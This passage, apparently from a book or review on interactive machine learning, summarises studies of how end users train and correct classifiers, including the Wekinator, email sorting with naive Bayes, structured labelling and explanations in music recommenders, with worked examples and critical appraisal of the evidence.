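| Horizontal position | −0.59 |
| Bow direction | −0.74 |

Some of these correlations may rest on as few as three versions, all from one musician, so their exact values are unreliable. But Fiebrink and colleagues convincingly explain the negative ones. In an early version of the horizontal position classifier, the cellist had mislabelled every example of one class. The examples were still easy to tell apart, so the model scored well in cross-validation but was useless on the cello. In other cases she had probably changed strings along with the gesture she was teaching, and the model had learned to recognise the string instead of the gesture.

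Cross-validation tests a model on held-back examples from the same faulty set, so it could not reveal these faults. The door display's accuracy figures had a similar weakness. The cellist discovered the faults by playing, because this gave the classifiers new examples like those she would produce in a concert. She eventually rated six of the eight classifiers 10 out of 10 and the other two 9.

### What people learned from the outputs

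The Wekinator offered no lessons in machine learning, but its users got better at training it by watching how it responded. Ten students reported learning to give clearer examples, for instance by tilting a sensor all the way instead of halfway. Some worked out on their own that they should record about the same number of examples of each kind. The cellist learned to vary the string and speed in her examples for easy problems, but to keep them constant at first for hard ones. When one model kept confusing two bow strokes, she found that her technique for one of them was at fault and improved it.

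Users also learned what they could reasonably ask of a model. Twelve students changed the gestures they planned to use, either because a model had failed to learn them or because it had done something better by accident. This flexibility helps to explain the Wekinator's success, because a musician can replace a gesture that a model cannot recognise. The phone's owner can't change how she holds her meetings just to make them easier to detect.

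These users mostly gained a functional mental model. They knew which actions tended to improve the result, but often could not tell why from the outputs alone. CueFlik's users had this difficulty when they made rules about what images meant rather than how they looked. Asked to invent their own rules, they chose subjects such as "sports action shots" and "religious iconography". CueFlik could not recognise sport, but many of these rules worked surprisingly well, because action shots in a search for "football" tend to share visual properties, such as close-ups of players and little visible grass.

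This success could mislead people. Some participants made a good visual rule and then tried to narrow it by adding pictures related in meaning but different in appearance. They expected CueFlik to keep the visual rule and add the new condition. Instead it recalculated all its weights, and the ranking changed in ways that seemed unpredictable. They could not have known from the earlier rankings that CueFlik had learned colours and shapes rather than sport.

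The cellist got around a similar limit by working with the researchers to build a display of the probability that a model assigned to each label. An articulation classifier often mislabelled three kinds of stroke, but the display showed her that each produced a recognisable pattern of probabilities. A few lines of code could have turned these patterns into the right answers. Someone who saw only the chosen label would have concluded that the model could not distinguish the strokes.

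In *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets*, Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues studied what people ask when they can see more than a model's outputs. Their program, BrainCel, fills empty spreadsheet cells with a nearest-neighbour model trained on rows the user has marked as correct. The seven participants came from humanities departments and had no background in statistics or machine learning. They first used a plain version that showed only the guesses, then the full version, which coloured each row by confidence and drew lines to the training rows behind each guess.

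All seven completed both tasks. One participant asked why a row was wrong when using the plain version, and why the model's confidence was still low for a row it had got right when using the full version. With the full version, participants had less trouble choosing what to do next but more often had difficulty understanding the model, which Sarkar and colleagues attributed to participants asking harder questions. Everyone used the full version second, so the study can't separate its effects from those of practice.

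Giving examples is only an indirect way to correct a model, even for a user who knows what it has learned. The phone's owner can label a recording as a radio, but cannot use the label to show which property of the sound identifies it. Other researchers let users correct the evidence a model uses, a method called feature feedback.

### When the user's own concept changes

Users often work out what they want to teach as they go, although everything so far assumes that they know from the start. Someone labelling web pages as "travel" or "not travel" may accept the first few hotel reviews, then decide that travel means planning a journey and reject some later ones without changing the early labels. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, called this change in the user's definition concept evolution. It produces contradictory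 examples that a learning algorithm cannot tell from real exceptions.

Even machine-learning experts label inconsistently over time. In a keynote talk, Amershi (2016) described a test in which nine of them labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37. For six of the nine, significantly more pages moved in one direction than the other. Carelessness would move about as many pages into a category as out of it, so this imbalance suggests that the experts' idea of the category had broadened or narrowed.

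Concept evolution also limits how useful accuracy is as a measure. If a person agrees with her own earlier labels only 82% of the time, a classifier that matches those labels perfectly will still disagree with her current judgment on about one page in five.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort items into groups within each category and tag the groups with a description. The person labelling travel pages could put all the hotel reviews in one group. If she changes her mind about them, she can see her earlier decisions together and move the whole group to "not travel". People can also merge or split groups, according to teaching slides from the University of Washington. In five experiments on how concepts evolve, including a controlled laboratory study, Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with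 the traditional method.

Consistent labels remove one source of error, but they don't guarantee a good classifier. Even if a person consistently labelled pictures as religious, CueFlik would still have only colours and shapes to learn from. Structured labelling also takes more thought per item.

*Machine Teaching* (2017) treated concept evolution as one of several problems that traditional machine learning neglects by concentrating on the learning algorithm. The paper proposed a discipline that would measure how productive the human teacher is with a given algorithm.

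Language models have since let people build a classifier by describing the category in a prompt, without labelling any examples. A description can state a reason directly, which an example cannot. It is less useful for things people recognise more easily than they can describe, such as the difference between two bow strokes. People also still need to look at examples, because someone who asks a language model to find travel pages may not realise she has to decide whether hotel reviews count until one appears in her results.

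## Correcting an email sorter by changing its reasons

Someone sorting her email may know that a message belongs in Personal because it came from her mother, or in Systems because it mentions a server. Between 2007 and 2011, Simone Stumpf, Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett and others, most of them at Oregon State University, studied whether people could give a classifier such reasons by correcting the words it relied on. People offered many corrections, but these often made the classifier worse.

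### How naive Bayes sorts a message

Most of this work used naive Bayes, the method Laksa used for sounds. In email, the features are words. The classifier lists all the words in the user's mail, apart from very common ones such as "the", and records which of them each message contains. For a new message, it calculates the probability of each folder f:

```
                       P(f) × P(W1 | f) × P(W2 | f) × ... × P(Wm | f)
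P(f | W1, ..., Wm)  =  ----------------------------------------------
                         the same product, added up over all folders
```

P(f) is the share of earlier messages that are in folder f. Each W records whether the new message contains a particular word, and P(W | f) is the probability that a message in folder f would match the new one on that word. Absent words therefore count as evidence too. If 30% of the messages in a folder contain "interview", P(W | f) is 0.3 for a new message with the word and 0.7 for one without it.

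Suppose a user has two folders of equal size, Systems and Resumes, and her mail contains only three words that matter. These are the invented proportions of messages in each folder that contain them:

| Word | Systems | Resumes |
|---|---|---|
| server | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| update | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| interview | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A message arrives announcing that an update will install overnight. It contains "update" but not the other two words:

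```
Systems:  0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.035
Resumes:  0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.040
```

Dividing each number by their sum gives Systems a probability of 47% and Resumes 53%, so the classifier puts the message in Resumes. The word "update" has no influence because it is equally common in both folders. The mistake comes entirely from the missing words, because the absence of "server" counts against Systems more than the absence of "interview" counts against Resumes.

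### Rules, keywords and similar messages

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, began on paper, so that no software would limit the corrections people could suggest. They used 122 messages that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. Thirteen students with no background in computer science received printouts of the messages, each with a predicted folder and an explanation. They could write on the printouts, cross things out or draw circles. Each student spent 15 minutes with each of three styles of explanation:

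- A rule, such as putting a message in Resumé if it came from a particular sender.
- Keywords, with up to five words that supported the chosen folder and up to five that counted against it.
- A similar message from the training examples, with the important words that the two messages shared.

The rules came from an algorithm called Ripper, whose predictions matched the employee's filing for 75% of the messages. The other two styles explained predictions from naive Bayes, which matched the employee's filing for 60%.

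Nine of the 13 students found the rules easiest to understand, three chose the keywords and one the similar messages. Nearly all could predict where a new message would go after seeing rules or keywords, but only four could after seeing similar messages. The words that counted against a folder confused people, and nobody commented on them favorably. Seven students liked the rules best, three the keywords and three the similar messages. Some enjoyed the similar-message explanations because they opened with "Wow!"

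The students made 331 comments or suggestions about what the algorithms should do differently:

| Correction | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in Enron News |
| Change a word's importance | 12% | Put "payroll" ahead of "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine features | 5% | Treat a first and last name as one item |
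| Use relationships | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other | 16% | Allow "not" in the rules |

Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the two algorithms could use 27% of the suggestions without major changes. These concerned words, their importance or combinations of them, and relied only on knowledge of English that a program could get from dictionaries or large collections of text. Another 24% were of the same types but needed common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" suggests a résumé. The rest would require new research. For instance, an algorithm that looks at one message at a time can't use the fact that a message is a reply.

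Some complaints were about the explanation rather than the classifier. One student objected that "points" was the only keyword in a similar-message explanation, but the classifier had used every word in the message. The explanation showed only the most heavily weighted words that the two messages had in common. Correcting the classifier would not have solved this problem, and a program that accepts corrections would need some way to distinguish the two kinds of complaint.

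### Building the corrections in

*Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) reports two further experiments, in which the researchers gave naive Bayes the students' corrections to words and their importance. They used only the Personal and Enron News folders, with 50 messages for training, 11 for corrections and 371 for testing. For comparison, the researchers trained a version that learned from the students' choice of folder but ignored their reasons.

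One experiment turned the corrections into constraints. The program dropped any word a student had rejected. If a student had promoted a word, the program had to give it a positive weight and treat it as better evidence than the ten most informative words the student had not chosen. The constraints reduced accuracy by about 5 percentage points when students corrected keyword explanations and 3 points when they corrected similar-message explanations. Students often promoted obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, that the classifier had already learned. In other cases they changed too few words to matter, or the constraints forced the classifier into poor values for everything else.

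The other experiment used a method the researchers called user co-training. In ordinary co-training, two classifiers use different information about the same messages and label unsorted messages for each other. Stumpf and colleagues replaced one classifier with words the student had chosen. The program counted how many of these words appeared in each unsorted message, took account of naive Bayes's confidence, and added the ten clearest cases to the training examples. The program could therefore use a few words from the student to label messages she had never seen.

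Corrections to keyword explanations raised average accuracy from 64% to 77% and improved 11 of the 13 students' classifiers. One classifier rose from 44% to 81%, while another fell from 65% to 51%. Corrections to similar-message explanations improved 7 of 12 classifiers, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. Even the 77% average was only slightly above the 76% that a program would have scored by putting every message in Personal, where 283 of the 371 test messages belonged.

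The basic idea has outlasted these algorithms. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a system that lets people tell its learning component which features of their examples are significant.

User co-training had worked with corrections collected in advance. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, built it into an email program to see what happened when people could watch their corrections take effect. Forty-three students had 40 minutes to correct folders and to add, remove or strengthen keywords. The researchers recovered usable logs for 30 of them. For 60% of these 30 students, the classifier that used all their corrections was more accurate than one trained on the original owners' filing of the same messages. The largest improvement was 54% and the largest loss was 46%. Students who took longer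 between messages tended to have better classifiers.

The program highlighted messages in red when their predicted folder changed. Twelve of the 43 students complained that a small correction could change the predictions for most of the inbox, which the researchers called a "wall of red". Another 16 complained that the program learned too little from what they told it. The students' filing matched the original owners' only 64.2% of the time, so some corrections would have looked wrong however well the algorithm used them.

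### Asking the email sorter why

The next prototype let people change the classifier's probabilities directly. *Fixing the program my computer learned* (Kulesza, Wong and colleagues, 2009) introduced it, and *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) described it more fully. The researchers modelled it on the Whyline.

A user could ask nine questions, including why a message would go to one folder, why it wouldn't go to another, why a word mattered to a folder, and why so many messages had just turned red. Every answer had some general text, and three also had a chart with a bar for each word. The height of a bar, between "Forbidden" and "Required", showed the probability that a message in the folder contained the word. These probabilities are the numbers in the worked example's table. When the user dragged a bar up or down,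 the program set the probability close to her choice and immediately recalculated every prediction. For a why-not question, the chart showed both folders' bars side by side, with an arrow that leaned towards the more likely folder.

Kulesza and colleagues wanted the explanation to describe the classifier's reasoning accurately, and they wanted the classifier to apply every correction. They decided against rule-based explanations, which people had understood best in 2007, because rules would have misrepresented naive Bayes. They also abandoned user co-training because it combined the user's weight for a word with the algorithm's own weight, so it appeared not to follow her corrections.

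An accurate chart can still be hard to use. Each bar shows how common a word is in a folder, but a word that is common in both folders may not affect the choice between them. In the researchers' example, a user wants to move a message from Resumes to Systems and lowers the bar for "please" under Systems because she seldom sees the word there. But if the message contains "please", lowering the bar makes the sorter less likely to choose Systems.

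To find out where people got stuck, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 22 students with no background in computer science, who worked in six pairs of women and five pairs of men. The pairs shared an imaginary mailbox at Enron with five folders of 20 messages each and had 40 minutes to sort 50 new messages. Dragging a message to a folder did not train the classifier, so the pairs had to use the charts to improve it.

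The pairs ran into an average of 29 barriers while filing 16 messages, and barriers were as common at the end as at the beginning. Difficulty choosing which word or message to change accounted for 40% of them. Another 28% involved working out how a change would affect, or had affected, the other predictions. One participant marked "resume" as required and asked, "Why didn't it change it?" Another 12% concerned which way or how far to move a bar, and in 3% the program's response surprised someone who thought they knew what to do.

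Programmers in an earlier study by Ko and others, by contrast, struggled most with using their tools and understanding the results. Kulesza and colleagues suggested that the difference arose because a programming language has a few constructs with very different purposes, while the email sorter had one simple construct, the bar, repeated for about 6,000 words.

Of people's requests for information, 42% were for specific advice about which words to change, how much to change them and what effect the changes would have. The prototype offered mostly general text, and one pair noticed that a new question brought up the same paragraph about word importance. The charts were more useful for understanding why a message was in the wrong folder than for working out what to do about it.

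The study doesn't show whether the charts made the classifier more accurate. The participants had not written or received the messages, so Kulesza and colleagues decided that the original filing was not a fair standard. Participants rated their own success at a median of three out of five. The researchers cited a later experiment, on a less subjective task, in which people who labelled features got significantly more accurate results than people who labelled whole items.

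### How one correction breaks another

The worked example shows why it was so hard to foresee the effects of a change. The user wants the message about the overnight update in Systems. She sees that "update" has the same low bar for both folders and raises it for Systems from 0.2 to 0.8. That fixes the message, but two other messages in her inbox were already in the right place:

| Words in the message | Right folder | Before | After |
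|---|---|---|---|
| update | Systems | Resumes, 53% | Systems, 78% |
| update, interview | Resumes | Resumes, 73% | Systems, 60% |
| server | Systems | Systems, 78% | Resumes, 53% |

The second message moves because it also contains "update". The third move is more surprising, since that message is about a server and doesn't contain the word she changed. It moves because, if 80% of Systems messages contain "update", a message without it is unlikely to be one of them. The user was right that "update" suggests Systems, and the classifier applied her change exactly, but it now sorts only one of the three messages correctly instead of two.

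A smaller change would have worked. Any value above about 0.23 moves the first message, and at 0.25 the other two stay where they are. The chart does not show this limit, and a user who wants to make her correction clear has good reason to drag the bar a long way.

In the real prototype, the classifier could also assign most of the inbox to a folder that had many more messages than the others. Kulesza and colleagues called this the popularity effect. Some pairs worked on one folder at a time, which made that folder temporarily popular, and a few changes could then send dozens of messages to it. P(f) contributed by favouring large folders, but the researchers attributed the effect mainly to overfitting. The classifier had learned accidental details of the few messages in the small folders. New messages rarely matched these details, so it assigned nearly all of them to the large folder. A valid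 correction to a small folder could make the overfitting worse.

### Differences between women and men

Pairs of women met an average of 33.3 barriers per session and pairs of men 24.4, although the men talked more and so had more chances to mention one. This overall difference was not statistically significant, but women had significantly more trouble choosing what to change (14 barriers per session, compared with 9 for men). Women also adjusted a wider range of words (106 in total, compared with 62) and filed fewer messages (13.0 per session, compared with 19.8).

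Kulesza and colleagues offered two explanations. The women had started with less confidence in their ability to use the software, scoring 38 out of 50 compared with 42 for the men, and pairs with lower confidence met more barriers. The women may also have preferred to consider all the evidence in a message before moving on, while the men moved on once the message had changed folder. The 2008 experiment fits the second explanation, since women added nearly twice as many keywords as men. Six of the seven people in that study who wanted a way to make the program unlearn something were women.

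With only 11 pairs, a few unusual ones could have produced most of these differences. Filing fewer messages was not necessarily worse, because the task was also to improve later predictions. The researchers' advice to support both thorough and quick ways of working would be sensible even if the differences were unrelated to gender.

### Faults of the interface and faults of the algorithm

Many of the participants' difficulties came from the way the prototype presented the classifier. It mixed the useful words in with thousands of others, gave general advice where people wanted specific advice, and did not let them preview a change. A designer could address these problems without changing how the classifier learns.

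Kulesza and colleagues considered showing only a few hundred of the most predictive words. The list would still be long, and it could omit a rare word that clearly identified one message. The explanation would also be less complete if the classifier still used the hidden words. Another option, sensitivity analysis, calculates how far a probability, such as the 0.23 in the worked example, must change to alter a prediction. It could show users which words to adjust to move the current message, but it can't identify which adjustment would be best for future mail.

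Other failures would have occurred with any interface. In the 2008 experiment, Stumpf and colleagues repeatedly retrained a classifier, adding one message each time and using the original owners' folders without participants' corrections. It recognised many of the Systems messages after training on 50 messages but almost none after 51. The classifiers became stable only after about 70 messages. A clearer display might have warned people of this instability, but it would not have prevented the wall of red. The popularity effect is also a fault of the algorithm, and Kulesza and colleagues regarded it as an open problem because real folders often contain few messages.

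Users can easily confuse the two sorts of fault, since in both cases the program seems to respond to them too little or too much. The faults also interact. In the worked example, a preview would have shown the user that raising "update" to 0.8 would misfile two messages, but it would help little if the classifier was about to reclassify the whole inbox anyway.

### The first proposal of explanatory debugging

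Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues named the approach in *Explanatory Debugging* (2010). They defined it as an exchange in which the program explains how it reached its decisions and the user explains where it went wrong. They moved from sorting email to coding transcripts, in which social scientists label segments of an interview or experiment with codes such as "Seeking Information". Researchers spend many hours on this, and each study usually has its own codes and too little data to train a classifier well.

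Kulesza and colleagues started with nine students, who corrected transcripts on paper. The students believed that a computer had chosen the codes, but a researcher had coded the transcripts by hand and the team had then changed 30% of the codes at random. At first, almost everyone thought the computer looked for single words. After reading explanations, seven thought it also used relationships between segments. Many of the students also treated probabilities as fixed rules, expecting the strongest clue always to determine the code. Kulesza and colleagues contrasted the change in beliefs with the persistent beliefs of the office workers in Tullio and colleagues' study. The comparison shows that explanations can change beliefs quickly, but not that they make beliefs more accurate, since there was no working program to check the students' beliefs against.

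The team then built AutoCoder, which predicted the remaining codes once the user had assigned three. It listed the features behind each prediction, and the user could delete them or add her own by highlighting words, punctuation or combinations from neighbouring segments. Seventy-four people, only one of whom had coded transcripts before, each used two of four versions:

| Version | Added to the basic explanations and corrections | Effect on accuracy |
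|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | No significant change |
| Logic | Explanations of absent features, and the number of segments each reason could affect | No significant change |
| Runtime | The program's certainty, and the share of segments with each code | 18% better on average |
| Combined | All four additions | No significant change |

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. They compared each classifier with one that learned from the same person's codes but not her explanations. With the runtime version, F1 scores ranged from 33% lower to 204% higher. In the other three versions, many people's changes lowered the score overall.

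These results don't fit well with the idea that people need to see more of a program's reasoning to correct it. The successful version added information about the program's results, while the version with the most information about its logic was the most frustrating. As in 2007, people found explanations of absent features confusing. The number showing how many segments a reason affected was meant to help people foresee a change's effects, but one participant wrote that it "means nothing to me". All four versions included basic explanations, however, so the study can't show how people would have done without any.

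The extra displays also influenced people in ways the researchers had not intended. Some followed the certainty chart when they were unsure of a code, and one felt obliged to agree with it. Another wanted to "teach the computer to be equal" after seeing that some codes were more common, although codes in a real transcript need not be equally common. Kulesza and colleagues did not resolve how to guide people towards helpful corrections. They returned to the question in 2015 with a set of principles and a new text classifier.

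### Choosing which predictions to check

A user has to check some predictions to judge whether a correction helped, but she can't check them all. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You are the only possible oracle*, treated this as a software testing problem. In testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct. The only oracle for a personal email sorter is its user, who probably knows nothing about testing. They developed ways to select a small set of predictions likely to reveal mistakes, and evaluated them on data with known answers and with real users.

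The group had already tested a system that helped people check a classifier methodically. In *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2011) found that people discovered significantly more mistakes with it than when they checked messages however they liked. In ten minutes, users could assess an average of 117 messages. With a larger collection of 1,448 messages, the system could assess 623 based on the same ten minutes of work.

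One simple strategy is to check the least certain predictions first. In the worked example, before the user changed anything, the only mistake was the message about the update, which was also the least certain prediction. After she raised the bar to 0.8, the two newly misclassified messages were the least certain, at 53% and 60%, so she would have found them immediately. But a classifier can also make mistakes with high certainty, especially if it fits a few examples too closely, and a user who follows this order will reach those mistakes last.

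## Two music recommender studies of mental models, soundness and completeness

People who tried to correct the email sorter often could not tell which word to change, but it was unclear whether understanding the classifier better would have helped them. Kulesza and colleagues studied this question with music recommenders. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), they taught some people how an internet radio station chose its songs and taught others only how to operate it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013) used printed explanations instead of a teacher, and varied how accurate and how complete the explanations were.

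### Teaching people how a radio station chooses songs

The station, called AuPair, played music by artists similar to one the listener had named. Listeners could rate songs, ask for something more energetic, tell the station to prefer or avoid music matching a description such as "garage rock", or exclude categories such as songs from the 1980s.

AuPair compared artists by the words people used to describe their music. A word counted for more if it was common in descriptions of one artist but rare in descriptions of others. The usual formula multiplies the word's frequency for that artist by a logarithm:

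```
weight = frequency × ln(number of artists / number of artists described with the word)
```

AuPair had about 5,300 artists. Suppose people describe 1,000 of them with the word "oldies" but only 20 with "Merseybeat", a name for early-1960s Liverpool pop. The natural logarithms of 5,300/1,000 and 5,300/20 are about 1.7 and 5.6, so "Merseybeat" has more than three times the weight of "oldies" for an artist described equally often with both. A listener who knows this can steer the station more effectively by choosing rare words.

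Sixty-two people took part, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. They all had the same 15-minute lesson on AuPair's controls. Thirty, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how the station worked, including how it weighted words, where the descriptions came from and which properties it extracted from the recordings. Everyone then used AuPair on their own over five days. The researchers asked them to spend at least two hours on it and create at least three stations.

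Before and after the five days, participants answered six questions about which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as getting more music by artists similar to the Beatles. A right answer earned 1 to 4 points, depending on how many options the participant had ruled out, and a wrong answer lost the same number. Scores could therefore range from −24, for someone who was always confident and always wrong, to +24.

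The taught group scored significantly higher on both days (p = .004 on the first and p < .001 on the last). Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so people remembered what they had learned but did not learn much more from using the station. The untaught group nevertheless became more confident. Their rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 out of 7 to 5.25, close to the taught group's final rating of 5.3.

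Kulesza and colleagues contrasted this with the Wekinator, whose users had learned a lot from watching it respond. The difference may come from the feedback. A musician can repeat a gesture and immediately hear whether the model has improved, but a listener who asks for mellower music and gets an unsuitable song can't tell whether the station misinterpreted the request, gave it too little weight or had nothing better to play.

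*Tell Me More?* also supports Tullio and colleagues' suspicion that the office workers had needed to know how the door display used its inputs, not only what they were. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, calls the study perhaps one of the cleanest comparisons of explanation with no explanation. Random assignment justifies much of this praise, but the taught group had twice as much instruction. The researchers had also planned the extra lesson by going through every control and describing how the recommender would respond, which is close to what the questions tested. The experiment shows that people can learn how such a system works from a short lesson with a human teacher, but not that they would learn as much from explanations on a screen.

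### What the correlations can show

The researchers expected better understanding to give people better control. They could not measure control directly, because only the listener can judge whether a playlist is right, so they asked people how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the taught and untaught groups (p = .129), and it was not significantly related to how well people understood the station at the end (p = .272).

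The researchers found a connection only when they looked at how much each person's understanding had changed over the five days:

| Measure compared with improvement in understanding | Strength | p |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the effort of adjusting was worthwhile | explains 7% of the variation | .041 |
| Satisfaction with the playlists | explains 6% of the variation | .053 |
| Time spent listening and adjusting | correlation of −.27 | .032 |
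| Number of adjustments and checks, taught group | correlation of +.39 | .031 |
| Number of adjustments and checks, untaught group | correlation of +.01 | .952 |

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that people whose understanding improved most could adjust the station more efficiently and were more satisfied with the result. This is plausible, but the correlations are weak and have other possible explanations. Someone who enjoys tinkering may make more adjustments, learn more from them and find the effort more worthwhile, even if the learning didn't cause the enjoyment. People may also have improved their understanding because their adjustments were working. Less time with AuPair doesn't necessarily mean greater efficiency, since the total included time spent listening to music.

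The researchers considered whether making adjustments had taught people how the station worked. They thought this unlikely because the untaught group showed no such correlation. But with about 30 people in each group, correlations of .39 and .01 do not differ significantly (p is about .13), so the contrast is weak evidence that the lesson made the difference.

The evidence on confidence has a similar gap. Participants rated how well they could solve problems with unfamiliar software, and these ratings rose for 22 of the 30 people in the taught group and 16 of the 32 in the untaught group. The researchers compared the 22 with the 15 expected from an even split and found a significant difference (p = .011). A direct comparison of the two groups falls just short of significance (p is about .06).

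The experiment is more convincing on whether the teaching burdened people. The taught group had much more to think about, but did not find AuPair significantly more demanding or frustrating than the untaught group did. Its members tended to complain that the station was "simplistic" or "annoying", while the untaught group chose words such as "confusing" and "overwhelming".

### A recommender with many moving parts

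For the 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues built a two-stage recommender, partly to have more to explain. Each participant named five artists they would like to hear. The program searched records of about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the participant's 15 nearest neighbours, the users whose listening overlapped most with the participant's list. It then took 20 artists from the neighbours' listening and collected the 25 most popular songs by each, for a total of 500 candidates.

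It then used 100 decision trees to choose among them. It trained the trees on 1,500 songs popular with the neighbours, as examples of what the participant would like, and 1,500 songs popular with very different listeners, as examples of what the participant would not like. It built each tree from a random selection of these songs, so the trees applied different tests to properties such as loudness, tempo and "danceability". If 93 of the 100 trees predicted that the participant would like a song, the program gave that song a certainty of 93%. It recommended the eight songs with the highest certainty.

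The researchers varied soundness, the truthfulness of each part of an explanation, only on the sheet that explained why the program had chosen a song. The most truthful version described the 100 trees and showed four of them. For a less truthful version, the researchers trained a single tree to imitate the predictions of all 100 and presented it as the program's reasoning. The least truthful version was a rule based on one property. For a song by Gotye, this version gave the song's danceability as the reason and marked the other six properties as "not used for this prediction", although the real trees could use them all.

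The researchers varied completeness, the share of the system that an explanation covers, by changing the number of neighbours they showed. They also included or left out the program's certainty on the song sheet and a separate flow chart of the whole process. Everyone received a full list of the program's inputs.

| Condition | People | Explanation of the song choice | Neighbours shown | Certainty | Flow chart |
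|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and full | 4 | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate | 5 | One imitation tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| True but partial | 4 | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Simplified but full | 4 | One-property rule | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The 17 participants had no background in computer science. Each listened to up to eight recommended songs with the sheets at hand, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. Participants then completed a questionnaire. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

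### What people understood and trusted

People with the true and full explanations had three of the top four scores. In the questionnaire, they were the only ones to describe correctly how the program chose songs, and only one of them made any incorrect statement. The simplified but full version had the second-highest average. Most people with the intermediate version scored near the bottom, as did people with the true but partial one. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the intermediate version to work best and the true and full one to overwhelm people with information.

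The sheets about the 100 trees were difficult. Among people who also had the flow chart, those with these sheets looked at it about half as often as those with the one-property rule. People with the tree sheets also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times each on average, compared with 3.3 for everyone else. One woman kept leafing back through the sheets for earlier songs to see what they had in common. People who had the tree sheets but no flow chart to show where the trees fitted into the process got some of the worst scores.

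Certainty information made almost no difference. Only two of the 13 people who had it mentioned it, once each. The researchers had asked why the program chose a song, which a certainty figure of 93% doesn't help explain. The information might have mattered more if people had been deciding which recommendations to accept.

Every participant at some point assumed the program had information it did not have, such as the tone of a singer's voice. One woman read the list of inputs several times, still asked whether the program used the lyrics, and reread the list before concluding that it probably did not. A complete list of inputs can fail to convince people that it is complete, perhaps because they start from what matters to them in a song. People with the true and full explanations were the most convinced that nothing important was missing. They rated completeness at 18 out of 21, compared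 with an overall average of 13.

Three of the four people with the one-property rule gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. One could not understand why the sheets kept listing loudness but never energy. Their distrust was partly justified, since the sheets misrepresented the program, but they also distrusted other parts of the explanation. They rated their explanations as incomplete too, although they had every sheet. In general, participants did not distinguish soundness from completeness, and their ratings of the two differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

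### Attention as an investment

Kulesza and colleagues also asked whether reading the explanations was worth the effort. They expected the answer to follow the attention investment model, which Blackwell proposed in *First Steps in Programming* (2002) to explain why people do or don't automate a task. In this model, people weigh the attention a method will take now against the attention it will save later and the risk that it will save nothing.

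Blackwell's example is a spelling mistake that occurs throughout a document. The writer can correct each occurrence by hand, or set up a search-and-replace command that may miss some of them or change the wrong words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each manual correction takes one unit of attention and setting up the command takes 10. If the command fails, the writer still has to make every correction by hand.

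| Occurrences | Writer's estimate of the risk of failure | Cost by hand | Expected cost of the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 30 | 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 |
| 5 | 20% | 5 | 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 |
| 30 | 70% | 30 | 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 31 |

The command is worth setting up for a long document but not for a short one. A writer who has often seen such commands go wrong will avoid it even for a long document, and Blackwell pointed out that this can be rational given that experience. People who stay up late to press "record" because they don't trust themselves to program the video recorder make a similar choice.

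Reading an explanation is an investment of the same kind. The reader spends effort understanding it, and in return she may be able to correct the recommender or rely on it sensibly. She risks reading it and still not knowing what to do. A longer explanation takes more effort, but it can still be the better investment if it makes success more likely. The model also fits Bunt and colleagues' finding that people had little interest in explanations of systems such as search suggestions. Kulesza and colleagues noted that those people had no direct control over the system's reasoning, so they had little to gain from understanding it.

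To estimate the benefit in the music study, the researchers asked participants whether the time and effort would be worthwhile if the recommendations improved, and whether they would spend as long learning about other recommenders. From the scores for these answers, they subtracted ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The two versions with the flow chart and all 15 neighbours scored much higher than the others. The simplified but full version scored highest, at more than three times the score of either the intermediate version or the true but partial one.

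The order is informative, but the ratio means little, because subtracting three ratings from two gives a scale with no natural zero. People were also imagining the benefit, since they had not seen any improvement. The results do show that leaving things out doesn't necessarily make an explanation easier to read. The true but partial version covered less of the program than any other, yet people found it the most demanding, probably because they could not make sense of it.

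### Is completeness more important than soundness?

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness was more important than soundness. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, repeats this conclusion in its summary of the study. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports only that completeness was important in a qualitative study.

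That caution is justified because each condition had four or five people, so one unusually quick or careless participant could change a group's rank. The researchers also reported no statistical tests of the differences. They presented the work as qualitative, and its detailed observations of what people misunderstood are more reliable than its ranking of the groups.

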